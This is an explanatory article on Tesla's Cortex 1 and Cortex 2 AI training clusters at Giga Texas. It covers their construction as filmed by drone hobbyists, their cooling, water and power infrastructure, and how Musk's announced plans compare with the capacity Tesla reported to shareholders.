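# Tesla's Cortex AI training cluster at Giga Texas and the drone footage that tracked its construction

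## What Cortex is, where it was built and who filmed it

Cortex is a large group of AI chips that Tesla installed at Giga Texas, its factory outside Austin, in 2024 and 2025. Tesla uses the chips to train the software that drives its cars and the software that controls Optimus, its humanoid robot. They sit in the rear of an addition to the factory's south end. The cluster's name was simply Cortex until Tesla planned a second one in a separate building on the same site. The original then became Cortex 1 and the new one Cortex 2.

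Much of what outsiders know about the building comes from hobbyists with drones. They had been filming the factory since 2020 and were still filming when Tesla began the south extension. Their videos on YouTube and X showed parts of the cooling system arriving before Tesla had said publicly what the extension was for.

### Training clusters and the units that describe them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. To train it, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, many times over. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen at once. A GPU (graphics processing unit) suits this work because it has thousands of small arithmetic units that run in parallel. Cortex 1 mostly uses two GPU models from the chip company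 Nvidia, the H100 and the H200.

A training cluster is thousands of GPUs working on the same job. Typically, each GPU processes a share of the examples, and after every step the GPUs exchange their corrections to the model before starting the next. Slow links would leave them idle, so builders pack them closely in cabinets called racks and connect them with a fast network. Practically all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat, and close packing concentrates it, so the building needs a lot of cooling equipment outside, where a camera can see it.

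People usually describe the size of a cluster by its electrical power, measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. *Tesla's 'Cortex' Supercomputer Is What Its Robotaxi Hopes Ride On* (Kothari, 2024) cites a Duke University figure of 5 MW for a sports stadium during a game. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so a thousand of them need up to about 0.7 MW, not counting the processors, memory and network gear around them. A figure in megawatts is hard to use unless one knows whether it refers to IT power, which is the capacity that all of this computing equipment needs together, or total facility power, which also includes cooling, power conversion and lighting.

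Chips also differ in speed, so analysts measure a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as roughly one.

Tesla needs this much computing power because it works with so much video. According to Kothari, it gathers footage from millions of its cars, processes it in data centers, and sends the resulting software back to the cars over the air. That software is Full Self-Driving (FSD), which at the time still needed a driver's constant supervision. In its *Q4 and FY 2024 Update* to shareholders, Tesla credited Cortex with helping to produce version 13 of FSD, for which it used 4.2 times as much data and higher-resolution video. On an earnings call in January 2025, Data Center Dynamics reported, Musk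 said the training needs of the Optimus robot were "probably at least 10x" those of the car.

It is hard to tell how much the extra chips helped, because version 13 also had a redesigned controller and a shorter delay between camera and steering, and Tesla did not separate the cluster's share of the improvement from the rest. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, was sceptical when Musk first showed Cortex in August 2024, because he had said the year before that computing power no longer limited Tesla's training, and the site had seen little improvement in the software since.

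### Cortex and Dojo

Coverage from early 2024 calls the same building Dojo, the name of Tesla's project to design training computers around its own chip. Tesla presented that chip, the D1, in August 2021, along with a water-cooled tile that holds 25 D1s. Cortex instead runs on chips that Tesla bought from Nvidia.

The mix-up between Dojo and Cortex started inside the project. In April 2024, Electrek reported that people involved with the Austin data center called it "Dojo", but that two people familiar with it said it would use Nvidia hardware. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics also wrote about a planned Dojo supercomputer site in Austin. By early 2025, it described Dojo and Cortex as different systems and noted that Tesla's shareholder report for the end of 2024 did not mention Dojo.

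Spring 2024 articles about "Dojo in Austin" are about Cortex 1, the Nvidia cluster that Tesla reported as complete at the end of that year. The Dojo label had some basis. Musk said in the summer of 2024 that about half of the Austin cluster's hardware would eventually be Tesla's own, and Tesla was also planning a separate $500 million Dojo installation in New York, which made the two sites easy to confuse. Tesla reportedly disbanded the Dojo project in August 2025 and restarted it in January 2026.

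### The pilots and the rules they fly under

Jeff Roberts was among the earliest of the regular pilots. Electrek (2021) reported in March 2021 that several people were making regular flights over the site, and showed a 20-minute flyover by Roberts. *Inside Elon Musk's mystery plan for Texas* (Ferris, 2022) reported that he had been making the flights for more than 600 days. He parked on the shoulder of a highway and flew his drone around the building, which was three-quarters of a mile long, and over the surrounding land. The flight took almost eight minutes. Roberts was 56 and ran an equipment rental business with 30 employees. His YouTube channel had begun as a private obsession, but by then it earned enough to pay his monthly mortgage.

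News outlets had also come to rely on Roberts' pictures. Fox Business' *Austin drone operator captures intriguing first photos of Tesla Model Ys* reported possible early production at the factory based on a photo he had posted, after Tesla did not respond to a request for comment.

Joe Tegtmeyer, the best known of the group, is a retired Air Force pilot from San Antonio. DroneXL's *San Antonian Joe Tegtmeyer’s Unique Perspective on Tesla* (2024) reported that he had more than 33,000 subscribers on YouTube and nearly 50,000 followers on X in April 2024. He also films SpaceX's launch site and the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business. In a video description, he lists three consumer drones made by DJI and points viewers to the channels of Roberts and another pilot, Brad Sloan. He talks through the changes on the site as he shows them, and Teslarati, a Tesla news site, has reproduced his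 maps, which mark each construction zone.

None of these people is a neutral observer. Ferris calls Roberts a devotee of Musk. Tegtmeyer has owned three Teslas, offers viewers a referral code for buying one, and told DroneXL that he wanted to give "the rest of the story" behind the headlines. He also told the site that he and the others are allowed to fly at Giga Texas "because of Elon Musk". DroneDJ reported that Musk gave similar permission to another hobby pilot. The footage is still good evidence of the construction it shows, but the commentary deserves more caution. A pilot who wants to keep his permission also has some reason to leave out anything Musk would not want online.

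Chapter 423 of the Texas Government Code, *Use of Unmanned Aircraft*, makes it an offence to use a drone to capture an image of private property "with the intent to conduct surveillance" on it. Publishing such an image is a more serious misdemeanour than taking it, and the owner can sue for $5,000 over the images from one episode, or $10,000 for publishing them. But the chapter allows filming with the consent of the property's owner or lawful occupant, which is probably why Tegtmeyer states in his video description that he flies with the permission of Tesla and Musk.

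A pilot who filmed without consent could not count on press freedom as a defence. In October 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a broad constitutional challenge by press groups, reversing a lower court that had blocked enforcement. Willett (2023), in *National Press v. McCraw*, noted that none of the law's roughly twenty-one exemptions covers the press, though the ruling left room for constitutional defences in individual prosecutions. Enforcement had been light. State police had issued warnings and citations a few times, and the only prosecution discussed in the case was of someone who had secretly photographed a neighbour.

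The Federal Aviation Administration's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations (Part 107)* (2020) sets out the rules for commercial drone pilots, a group that plausibly includes anyone who makes a living from a drone video channel. They must hold a pilot certificate, register each drone, keep it within sight and stay within 400 feet of the ground or of a structure. In controlled airspace they also need authorization from air traffic control, which they can often get in seconds through an app. Giga Texas lies in Class C controlled airspace, according to a note by Roberts in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds ‘Cyber Helipad’ to Giga Texas, Along with ‘Cyber’ Planters* (2022). Austin's airport is about ten minutes away by car. Roberts worried at the time that drones would be barred from the air around Tesla's new helipad once it was in operation.

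A camera at the 400-foot federal height limit cannot fit a building that long into a view straight down, so a shot of the whole factory has to be taken at an angle, and anyone who measures from it has to correct for that. A second Texas offence is flying at or below 400 feet over a fenced electrical substation or switching station. Because the federal limit keeps drones from flying higher, a pilot who wants to film high-voltage equipment from directly above generally needs either the owner's written consent or a commercial flight that complies with every FAA rule.

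### How the building went up

The public record of the construction mixes drone footage, leaks from people inside the project, and statements by Tesla or Musk.

In mid-April 2024 Musk toured the site and was "furious", according to a report by The Information that Data Center Dynamics summarised. The ground floor and most of the roof were missing. Bad weather and late deliveries were partly to blame. The Boring Company was also supposed to build a road tunnel under the building so that Cybertrucks, Tesla's pickups, could drive themselves across the campus, and nobody could lay the ground floor until the tunnel was built.

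Musk then dismissed Amir Mirshahi, the project's director of infrastructure. Data Center Dynamics puts the dismissal a week before Tesla laid off a tenth of its staff. Electrek, citing its own sources, also reported that the data center was late, but placed Mirshahi's departure among those layoffs. Its sources added that Musk had shut down work on a cheaper car at the plant, moved that project's resources to the robotaxi program and the data center, and brought the switch-on date forward to 20 August. Construction was then entering some of the hardest months for building in Austin.

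The delay is fairly well established, because two newsrooms reported it, apparently from separate sources. Only The Information reported the state of the roof and floor, though a drone could have checked whether the roof was missing.

On 19 May Roberts filmed the extension again, and this time Musk replied to the video on X. He said the rear portion, furthest from the glass front, would be a "super dense, water-cooled supercomputer cluster". Until then, the building's purpose had only been leaked. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk confirms supercomputer cluster location at Giga Texas* reported the reply.

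Tegtmeyer compared Musk's description with his own pictures. He pointed to mezzanine levels in photos of the extension, and to cooling pipes that workers had been making elsewhere on the site and moving to the south end. He placed the cluster near the middle of the extension, which does not quite fit Musk's description. The pipes were in the footage before Musk wrote about water cooling, but a viewer could not have told from them alone that the building was for computers, since a car factory needs cooling pipes too.

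In June Musk said that the extension was almost complete. He had also confirmed diverting a shipment of Nvidia processors from Tesla to xAI, his private AI company, on the grounds that Tesla "didn't have anywhere to put the processors", as Electrek later recounted. Shareholders were suing him over the diversion, among other things, so he stood to benefit from this explanation, but it matches what the leaks had described in April.

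The 20 August target passed, and on 26 August Musk posted a video from inside the hall, using the name Cortex. Kothari describes aisles of black server racks behind glass doors, thick bundles of red and blue cable between them, and a loud hum. The video shows real racks, but Musk chose the angle, and it covers only a small section of the cluster. Electrek's sources said that the machines were running on a temporary cooling system, the permanent chiller plant was unfinished, the site needed more network feeders, and some people expected to wait until October.

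Tesla's own statements are the only source for when the cluster was finished. Data Center Dynamics reported that in October, chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja told investors Tesla was on track to have 50,000 GPUs deployed in Texas by the end of that month. The following January, Tesla announced that it had completed the deployment during the fourth quarter and published two pages of photographs of the cluster, but it gave no exact date. There may not have been a single completion date, since part of the hall was already running in August.

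## Cooling and power equipment seen from the air

Most of the technical detail in the drone flyovers concerns the cooling and power equipment, much of which is visible from the air. The chips in both clusters are under a roof, so a drone cannot film them.

### How heat leaves a data center

In a liquid-cooled server, a metal plate with fine channels sits on the chip, and a pump pushes coolant through the channels to carry off the heat. The warm coolant then flows to a heat exchanger, typically a stack of thin metal sheets with coolant on one side of each sheet and water on the other. Heat passes through the metal, but the two liquids never mix, so the coolant near the chips stays clean. All of this equipment is indoors, so it doesn't appear in drone footage.

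Large pipes carry the second stream of water to a cooling tower. A drone pilot who flies often enough can film these pipes while they lie in open trenches or on unfinished floors. In the tower, the water trickles over plastic sheets while a fan pulls air through it. A little of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water collects in a basin and returns to the heat exchanger. The housing and fan are easy to see from above, as is the plume of fog that a working tower can give off in cold weather.

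A cooling tower cannot cool water below a limit that rises with the temperature and humidity of the air, so it is less effective in a Texas summer. An operator that needs colder water adds chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Permanent chillers are often in a plant room, but temporary ones usually stand outside, where a drone can film them.

For a sense of scale, each cooling tower at the computing company DUG's Houston data center is 20 feet high, 24 feet long and more than 14 feet wide, and is meant to cool 1.5 MW of computers, according to DUG's *Cooling Towers Go Up*. DUG's *Really Big Fans* adds that each of the ten towers has a fan four metres (13 feet) across. DUG submerges its servers in liquid instead of fitting plates to the chips. A picture of a tower does not show how the chips in the building are cooled, because the same towers would also work for air-cooled servers,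 with the water taking heat from the air in the room.

### The fans and tanks of Cortex 1

The cooling system of Cortex 1 drew wide attention in June 2024, when workers were installing its fans. TechSpot counted three fans in a YouTube video and reproduced a joke image with a graphics card pasted over them. Tom's Hardware reported that the fans would chill the cooling liquid. Neither site gave the fans' size. The finished building may have more than three fans, because TechSpot counted only those being installed at the time.

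In *Musk says Tesla supercomputing center aiming for 130MW power this year*, Visconti listed the rest of the system: four water tanks, very large underground water lines, and a cooling plant under construction on the building's second floor. Tegtmeyer had filmed the cooling structure that week. Regular flights can capture features such as the underground lines, which a single picture of the finished site would not show.

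The tanks and water lines make evaporative cooling likely. The fans alone are not enough evidence, because fans can look much the same from above on coolers that blow air over sealed pipes and evaporate no water. The purpose of the tanks is less clear. They could hold water to replace what evaporates, or a reserve of cold water in case a chiller stops.

TechSpot also reported that a crew was laying large black sheets over what appeared to be the groundwork for a reservoir. Tesla had not explained the work. The sheets show that the crew was lining a basin, but a factory site may need one for stormwater as well as for cooling.

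Installed equipment may not be working equipment: two months after the fans appeared, the computers were reportedly still on temporary cooling.

### How much water the site uses

Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a megawatt is one megajoule per second. If evaporation carried away all the heat, each megawatt of heat would evaporate about 0.4 kilograms of water per second, or roughly 9,400 gallons a day and 3.4 million gallons a year. Some of the heat leaves by warming the air instead, which reduces water use, but the operator also has to drain and replace some of the water as minerals build up in it, which increases water use.

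BASENOR's *Inside Tesla's Cortex AI Cooling* (2026), on the blog of a shop that sells Tesla accessories, describes underground rainwater tanks for Cortex 1 and a system that recycles most of the water. It adds that Tegtmeyer has disputed online estimates of the cluster's daily water use as too high. The recycling claim is plausible but gives little indication of total consumption. A tower that cools its water by 10°F evaporates only about 1% of it on each pass and recirculates the rest, but this loss repeats all day.

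Rain could supply only a small part of the water a large cluster needs. In its impact report for 2021, Tesla said it planned to collect runoff from a million square feet of roof, at least a quarter of the total, and store it underground. It expected this to save 7.5 million gallons of drinking water in an average year. Cooling towers would evaporate that much water removing about 2 MW of heat, far less than the 50,000 GPUs of Cortex 1 produce. Tesla may have enlarged the system since then. It also planned to supply the towers with water that condenses from humid air during air conditioning.

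Reclaimed water is a more promising supply. Austin Water's *Reclaimed Water System* describes it as treated wastewater that the utility filters and disinfects again for uses such as irrigation and cooling towers. Tesla wrote in its 2021 report, before Cortex existed, that local treated wastewater might be able to replace all the fresh water its cooling towers needed.

City records show Tesla building a reclaimed-water connection for Giga Texas. *Giga Texas Offsite Reclaimed Waterline*, a copy of one record on the construction-data site Zabalist, covers about 5,500 feet of 24-inch pipe, which the city approved in September 2023. Tesla had applied in May 2022, so it probably wanted the pipe for the factory. In July 2025 it applied to join another 1,850 feet of 42-inch pipe to that line, according to *Giga Texas Offsite Reclaimed Waterline Phase 2* on the same site, and the city was still reviewing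 the plan that December. Cortex 2 was under construction by then, but the application does not mention it.

The available water-use totals cover the whole site. The Austin Chronicle's *How Much of the Colorado Should We Leave Up to Elon Musk’s Discretion?* (2023) reported 127.7 million gallons for fiscal 2022, when the factory was open for only five months. Austin Current reported that annual use of treated water had reached 556 million gallons by 2025, about 68% more than in 2023, and that Tesla had become Austin Water's third-largest customer. Tesla did not reply when asked why its use had increased.

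Nobody outside Tesla can tell from these figures how much of the increase went to Cortex 1, which came into use during those two years. The increase is about 225 million gallons a year, enough to remove some 65 MW of heat continuously by evaporation, and a cluster could account for a good part of that. But the factory was also making cars, which takes a lot of water, and the cooling towers may run partly on rain or reclaimed water. Austin Water also serves only part of the site, so its total may leave out some of the water Tesla uses.

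The total was also in line with what Tesla had expected. In August 2023, well before Musk confirmed that there would be a cluster, the Austin Chronicle reported that County Commissioner Brigid Shea had received an estimate of 600 million gallons a year for the site.

In 2024 Tesla used a new state law to remove the land from Austin's jurisdiction, so the city's water-use policies no longer apply there, though Austin Water can still limit supply in an emergency. The Austin American-Statesman reported this in an aerial feature on 17 August 2026, which Sina's *“云游”全球物理AI中心* (2026) carries in Chinese. The newspaper based its overview on public records and regular observation near the factory after Tesla did not respond to requests for an interview or a tour. Tegtmeyer has said he contributed substantially to the feature, so it is not a fully independent check on his footage.

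### How electricity reaches the servers

Electricity arrives over a transmission line, typically at more than 100,000 volts. Utilities use high voltage because it wastes less power in the wires. At ten times the voltage, a line needs a tenth of the current to deliver the same power. The loss grows with the square of the current, so it falls to a hundredth.

The power line ends in the switchyard. Circuit breakers there can disconnect a faulty line or transformer, and heavy conductors divide the power among several large transformers. These lower the voltage so cables can distribute the power around the site. Smaller transformers near the servers lower the voltage again, to a few hundred volts, and power supplies in the racks convert the power to the direct current that chips use.

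A drone pilot can film the power line, the switchyard and the large transformers. The cables beyond them usually run underground or indoors, so it is hard to tell from a video which transformer feeds a cluster and which feeds the car factory. The equipment also doesn't show how much power the site is using, because operators often install a spare transformer and computers do not always run at full load. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity.

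### Why batteries stand beside a training cluster

Megapacks are the easiest part of the power supply to count from above, because each one is a separate container. At training clusters, their usual purpose is to smooth sudden swings in power demand. GPUs tend to work in step during training, so they all draw close to full power while they calculate and less while they exchange model updates. With tens of thousands of chips, total demand can rise or fall by many megawatts within a second. If the training job crashes, much of that demand disappears at once.

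Power stations cannot adjust their output as fast as the computers' demand changes, and large swings can disturb the grid's voltage and frequency for other customers. A battery can respond in a fraction of a second. It discharges when demand jumps and charges when demand drops, so the transmission line carries a steadier load. It can also keep the computers running through a short outage.

Blockchain.News' *Tesla Megapacks Power 500MW Cortex 2 GPU Cluster for Optimus Training* (2026) mentions spikes in power demand as a reason for the batteries at Cortex 2. BASENOR's *Giga Texas Cortex 2 Megapack Expansion Accelerates* (2026) puts more weight on protecting the computers from grid disturbances. Neither quotes Tesla on how it runs the batteries. This account of their purpose fits what such clusters need, but the drone footage shows only where the battery containers stand.

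An operator chooses how many Megapacks to install according to the power swings and outages it wants to cover. Two clusters of the same size could therefore have very different numbers of them, and the count does not measure how much electricity a cluster consumes. BASENOR cites a capacity of 3.9 megawatt-hours per Megapack, so 250 of them would store 975 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 100 MW load for almost ten hours or a 400 MW load for less than two and a half. They could deliver about 490 MW if they discharged over two hours, or half that over four.

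Some of the Megapacks at Giga Texas serve purposes other than AI training, so counting every container on the site would overstate the number used for it. Blockchain.News gives a combined figure of 140 for Cortex 1 and another storage facility at the south end of the factory. Teslarati's *Tesla Gigafactory Texas Megapack energy storage project gains approval* reported that the city had approved a 53-acre battery project to power the factory.

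### The construction of Cortex 2

The second cluster first appeared in public records as a support building. On 4 November 2024, Tesla applied for city approval of three "Central Campus Support Facilities", according to the copy of the record in Zabalist's *Giga Texas*. The record does not mention computers. Around May 2025, Teslarati's *Tesla is building Cortex 2.0 supercomputer facility in Giga Texas* reported, citing Tegtmeyer, that the name in the filings had changed to "Cortex 2.0". Workers were then building the shell on the north side of the site. The city's site plan still had the old name in February 2026, so the new one presumably appeared in other filings.

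The videos from that spring show a large building going up, but the paperwork identified it as a data center. Tegtmeyer was right about the building but thought it might be operating by late 2025, several months before the first workloads ran in April 2026.

Many of his later observations survive in BASENOR's blog posts, which quote or paraphrase what he wrote on X. The dates are useful, but the posts often add their own conclusions, and their numbers need checking. One post converts 2,200 cubic metres of water into 5.8 million gallons, which is ten times the correct figure.

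BASENOR's *Tesla Cortex 2.0 Powers Up in April* (2026) paraphrases his post of 10 March 2026, in which he said Tesla was completing the first part of the cooling system and the batteries, adding temporary chillers, and installing half of the planned computer cabinets before switching the cluster on. A drone can film chillers and unfinished cooling towers but not cabinets under a roof, so the cabinet figure must have come from someone with knowledge of the project or from a guess. The temporary chillers also mean that Cortex 2, like Cortex 1 in August 2024, did not rely only on its permanent towers for cooling when it started.

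On 11 May Tegtmeyer filmed a cooling tower for the second part, with a large maintenance cart on top. BASENOR took the cart as a sign that Tesla was already commissioning the tower, but workers could just as well use a cart to finish building one. In a 5 August post that BASENOR's *Giga Texas Expansion* (2026) quotes, Tegtmeyer described the second part of the cooling as "nearing operational status", which makes the blog's interpretation in May look premature.

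New supports for water tanks appeared near Cortex 2 in July. Tegtmeyer believed they belonged to a plant for recovering condensate, because Tesla's impact report for 2025 had described plans to save water. BASENOR's *Giga Texas Is Building a Condensation Reclamation Plant* (2026) points out that Tesla has not confirmed this. It also describes a plan in the impact report to use waste heat from the data center in the factory's paint shops. If Tesla builds that system, a pipe will carry some of the heat to the factory, leaving less for the cooling towers to remove.

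In May, the BASENOR blog cited reports about Supermicro, a server maker, for the claim that liquid cooling can cut the electricity cost of cooling by up to 89% compared with air. By August, BASENOR's *Giga Texas Power Expansion* (2026) described this as a saving that the Cortex 2 system was "reported to achieve". The figure is a general claim about liquid cooling and is not based on measurements at Cortex.

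The battery counts are more reliable, as long as deliveries are distinguished from installations. On 6 February 2026, Blockchain.News reported about 150 Megapacks at Cortex 2, summarising posts by Tegtmeyer and Sawyer Merritt, who comments on Tesla on X. It wrote in one passage that all of them were installed and in another that Tesla had delivered them but installed only some. The second account is the safer reading. The posts included an estimate that there was room for about 100 more.

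On 28 May Tegtmeyer spotted 18 new Megapacks along the western side of the building, eight of them already on permanent supports. BASENOR's report put the target at roughly 250, citing permits from that month. In August Tegtmeyer wrote that there would be about 260 when the work was complete, and that the new units would support the cooling as well as the computers. The two figures are close, but he may have drawn on the same permits. Megapacks still need wiring and testing after they are placed on their supports, and aerial pictures seldom show whether they have been switched on.

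Work on the grid connection continued over the same months. In February, Blockchain.News again gave two accounts, reporting both that Tesla was installing a sixth large transformer and that it was still on its way. Tegtmeyer also reported preparations for more A-frames, the steel structures that hold up the ends of overhead lines in a switchyard.

On 24 August he filmed new foundations for power poles in the switchyard and wrote that the expansion had been under way for about nine months, which puts its start around November 2025. BASENOR called the foundations the final structural phase, although the poles and wires still have to be installed. It also concluded that the second half of Cortex 2 could not start until the expansion was finished. That is possible, but the switchyard also supplies the car factory, and Tesla was building an Optimus factory on the same site. The pictures show that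 Tesla was preparing to bring in more power, but not how much of it would go to the cluster.

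## What Tesla and Musk said about the size of Cortex

Most of the 2024 figures for Cortex were plans that Musk announced on X. Tesla reported the number of installed chips in its quarterly shareholder updates. Press reports sometimes confused the two, so some coverage in mid-2025 said the cluster had 100,000 GPUs when Tesla was reporting the equivalent of 67,000.

Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s new AI supercluster will grow* quotes Musk's June 2024 post on power. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD Cortex AI supercluster is running at full capacity*, published in summer 2025, quotes his August 2024 post on chips. Tesla gave its own counts from January 2025 on in five updates: the January 2025 update, the July 2025 update attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025), the *Q3 2025 Update* (2025), the *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and the *Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

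The updates are better evidence than the posts because Tesla writes them for investors and submits them to the US securities regulator. But the numbers are still Tesla's own, and Tesla "furnishes" the updates instead of "filing" them, which exempts them from one of the legal liabilities that apply to filed reports.

| Date | Source | Figure | Unit | Plan or installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Musk on X, in Electrek | About 130 that year, over 500 in about 18 months, half Tesla hardware | MW of "power & cooling" | Plan |
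| July 2024 | Tesla earnings call | 50,000 H100s plus 20,000 units of Tesla hardware | Chips and computers | Plan |
| August 2024 | Musk on X, in Tesla Oracle | About 100,000 H100s and H200s | GPUs | Plan |
| October 2024 | Tesla's finance chief, in Data Center Dynamics | 50,000 by the end of the month | GPUs | Plan |
| January 2025 | Tesla | About 50,000 | H100s | Installed |
| June 2025 | Musk, in Tesla Oracle | "Full capacity" | None given | Report of use, without a count |
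| July 2025 | Tesla | 67,000 | H100-equivalents | Installed |
| October 2025 | Tesla | 81,000 | H100-equivalents | Installed |
| April 2026 | Tesla | Cortex 1 over 100,000; Cortex 2 over 130,000 | H100-equivalents | Cortex 1 installed; Cortex 2 partly expected |
| July 2026 | Tesla | Cortex 1 over 90; Cortex 2 over 115 | MW | Installed |

### Musk's plans and the videos he was answering

On 20 June 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla was "sizing for ~130MW of power & cooling this year". He expected more than 500 MW "over next 18 months or so", around the end of 2025. He did not explain what the 130 MW covered. He may have meant total facility power, or a power supply and a cooling system that could each handle 130 MW of computers. Before Musk's post, Electrek had heard of a 100 MW cluster due by August.

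Musk also wanted about half of the hardware to be Tesla's own. The plan from the July earnings call had a smaller Tesla share, 20,000 of 70,000 units, or 29%, although Musk may have been measuring the half in megawatts or thinking of a later stage. It is also unclear which hardware he meant. Electrek noticed that he seemed to be counting HW4, the computer that runs the driving software inside Tesla's cars, as part of the training cluster, so the Tesla half did not have to consist of Dojo chips.

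In August, Musk doubled the number of Nvidia chips he said the cluster would have. He wrote that it "will be ~100k H100/H200 with massive storage" for training FSD and Optimus on video. He gave no date in that sentence, which many later articles about Cortex refer to.

Musk made several of these disclosures in response to drone footage. He revealed the building's purpose in May 2024 in a reply to one of Roberts' flyovers, and a month later he gave the 130 MW and 500 MW figures while commenting on drone videos of the extension. In June 2025, after someone shared a clip on X from Tegtmeyer's coverage that showed Cortex 1's fans blowing out heat, Musk confirmed that the cluster was running at full capacity.

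Within about five weeks in the spring of 2024, drone pilots' videos prompted Musk to disclose the building's purpose, cooling method and planned power, roughly seven months before Tesla reported that the cluster was complete. He might have shared these details anyway, just as he posted his own video from inside the hall that August, but the flyovers probably affected when the public found out.

The short reply to the video did not define "full capacity," which could mean that every installed chip was busy, that the power and cooling had reached their limit, or that Tesla had installed everything it planned to. Tesla's next shareholder update, a month later, ruled out the last meaning.

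### What Tesla reported as installed

In January 2025 Tesla described the completed cluster as having about 50,000 H100s. It also reported that its company-wide training capacity grew by more than 400% during 2024, to over five times what it had been at the start of the year. If the 50,000 chips in Austin were the only addition, Tesla began 2024 with fewer than 12,500 H100-equivalents. It could have started with more if it also added chips elsewhere.

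In the second quarter of 2025, Tesla added 16,000 H200s, bringing Cortex to 67,000 H100-equivalents. Fortune (2025) correctly reported this as an expansion of nearly a third. The figures add up if the original "about 50,000" was closer to 51,000.

The cluster therefore had between 50,000 and 67,000 H100-equivalents when Musk said it was at full capacity. He most likely meant that Tesla was using all the chips it had. The building had not reached its limit, because the count rose to 81,000 by October 2025 and more than 100,000 by April 2026.

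The April 2026 update was the first of these five to list the clusters separately. Tesla put Cortex 1 at more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, with the status "Production", and Cortex 2 at more than 130,000, with the status "Early Ramp". Both figures are in a table headed "Installed Annual Capacity", but according to a note under it, early-ramp capacity "includes expected capacity". Cortex 2 had just started running training jobs, and some of the 130,000 may not have been in the building yet.

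Converge Digest (2026) reported the 130,000 as installed and left out the note. But Tegtmeyer had written in March that Tesla would install half of the computer cabinets before switching the cluster on. If he was right, the number installed at the start was closer to 65,000.

Three months later Tesla replaced the chip counts in its capacity table with megawatts, listing more than 90 MW for Cortex 1 and more than 115 MW for Cortex 2. It now listed both as in production, so the note about expected capacity no longer applied to Cortex 2. A chart in the same update uses the label "MW of Compute", which suggests that the figures include power for IT equipment but not for cooling, though Tesla did not define the term.

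Megawatts are a reasonable measure for a cluster with several generations of chips, since counting the chips is awkward. But the change of unit means the July figures can't be compared directly with the April ones. An outsider has to assume how much power each H100-equivalent needs, and newer chips generally need less for the same arithmetic.

Tesla also reported that its computing capacity in Texas, measured in megawatts, more than doubled during the first half of 2026. This is consistent with its other figures. If Cortex 1 had about 90 MW at the start of the year, adding 115 MW at Cortex 2 would multiply the total by about 2.3.

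Tesla expected Cortex 2 to keep growing during the rest of 2026. BASENOR's *Tesla's Texas AI Compute Is Tripling* (2026) gives a target of about 400 MW in Texas by late in the year. Tesla gave no year-end figure in its text. The scale on its July chart of existing and planned capacity goes up to 400 MW, but this is only the chart's upper limit, not a target.

Tesla published its next quarterly results on 21 October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, reported that operating income had fallen 56% as spending on AI and Optimus climbed. That spending covers all of Tesla's AI and robot work, so it does not indicate the size of Cortex.

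### Which plans Tesla met

Tesla came closest to its schedule with the first 50,000 GPUs. They were due by the end of October 2024, and Tesla finished installing them that quarter, at most two months late. Musk's 100,000 H100s and H200s took much longer. Cortex 1 passed the equivalent of 100,000 between the October 2025 and April 2026 updates, at least 14 months after his post. It is hard to call this late because he had set no deadline in the post. Tesla may also have used fewer but faster chips to reach that total.

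The 130 MW is harder to judge. In January 2025 Tesla gave a chip count for Cortex but no power figure. The computers probably needed far less than 130 MW then, because the July 2026 figure of more than 90 MW is for a cluster about twice as large. But Musk had been talking about the size of the power supply and cooling, which Tesla could have built with room for more chips.

Tesla missed the 500 MW target, which was due around the end of 2025. Cortex 2 was still under construction then, and in July 2026 the two clusters together had a little over 205 MW by Tesla's minimum figures. Even if Musk meant total facility power, cooling and conversion losses would have to add almost 300 MW to reach his number, which is more than the computers themselves need. Tesla's table gives each figure as "more than" a stated amount, so the actual total could be higher, but surely not by enough to close that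 gap.

Musk had been commenting on videos of the south extension, but Tesla put the next large block of capacity, Cortex 2, in a separate building. A February 2026 Blockchain.News headline called Cortex 2 a "500MW" cluster, two months before it ran its first training jobs. Tesla's July figures put it at less than a quarter of that size, though a later expansion could still reach 500 MW.

Tesla's own hardware has so far made up well under half of the Austin capacity. In the summer of 2025, Tesla Oracle said Cortex relied only on H100s and H200s. None of the five shareholder updates reports the 20,000 units of Tesla hardware from the July 2024 plan. A figure in H100-equivalents could include them, but Tesla would have had good reason to advertise its own chips if it had installed them.

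According to *Tesla Q2 2025 Earnings Analysis* (sergeycyw, 2025), Tesla was still planning a second Dojo computer for 2026 at the time of its July 2025 earnings call. It reportedly disbanded the Dojo team the next month. Tesla later restarted the project, and in April 2026 it wrote that it was continuing to develop Dojo 3 to reduce the cost of training "over time". The plan for half the hardware to be Tesla's own is therefore dormant, but Tesla may return to it.

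### How 100,000 GPUs became attached to everything

Musk wrote in August 2024 that Cortex would have about 100,000 GPUs. Only one cluster had that name at the time, so readers could assume he meant the building in his video, although Tesla was still installing the first 50,000.

The 100,000 figure also applied to another of Musk's companies, xAI, which had ordered that many H100s for a separate supercomputer. Tom's Hardware warned readers in July not to confuse the two projects (*Elon Musk's liquid-cooled 'Gigafactory' AI data centers get a plug*, 2024), but the site's own headline blurred the distinction by giving them a combined total of 350,000 Nvidia GPUs. Of these, 50,000 were Tesla's, and the other 300,000 were chips that xAI planned to add the following summer.

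The remark about full capacity in June 2025 then made the planned number of GPUs look like the number installed. Tesla Oracle compared Musk's new comment with his post from the year before, treated the original 50,000 GPUs as "50% capacity", and calculated what Cortex would contribute with 100,000. It also reported online estimates that "the 100k GPUs" used up to 8 million gallons of water a day. Evaporating that much water would remove about 850 MW of heat, far more than even the 500 MW Musk had planned for, so those estimates were wrong about more than the chip count.

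In the same article, Tesla Oracle assumed that a second cluster would add as much computing power as the first, so a reader who believed that Cortex 1 had 100,000 GPUs could conclude that Cortex 2 would have another 100,000. Readers could not check this against a chip count from Tesla, which did not publish its figure of more than 130,000 for the new building until April 2026.

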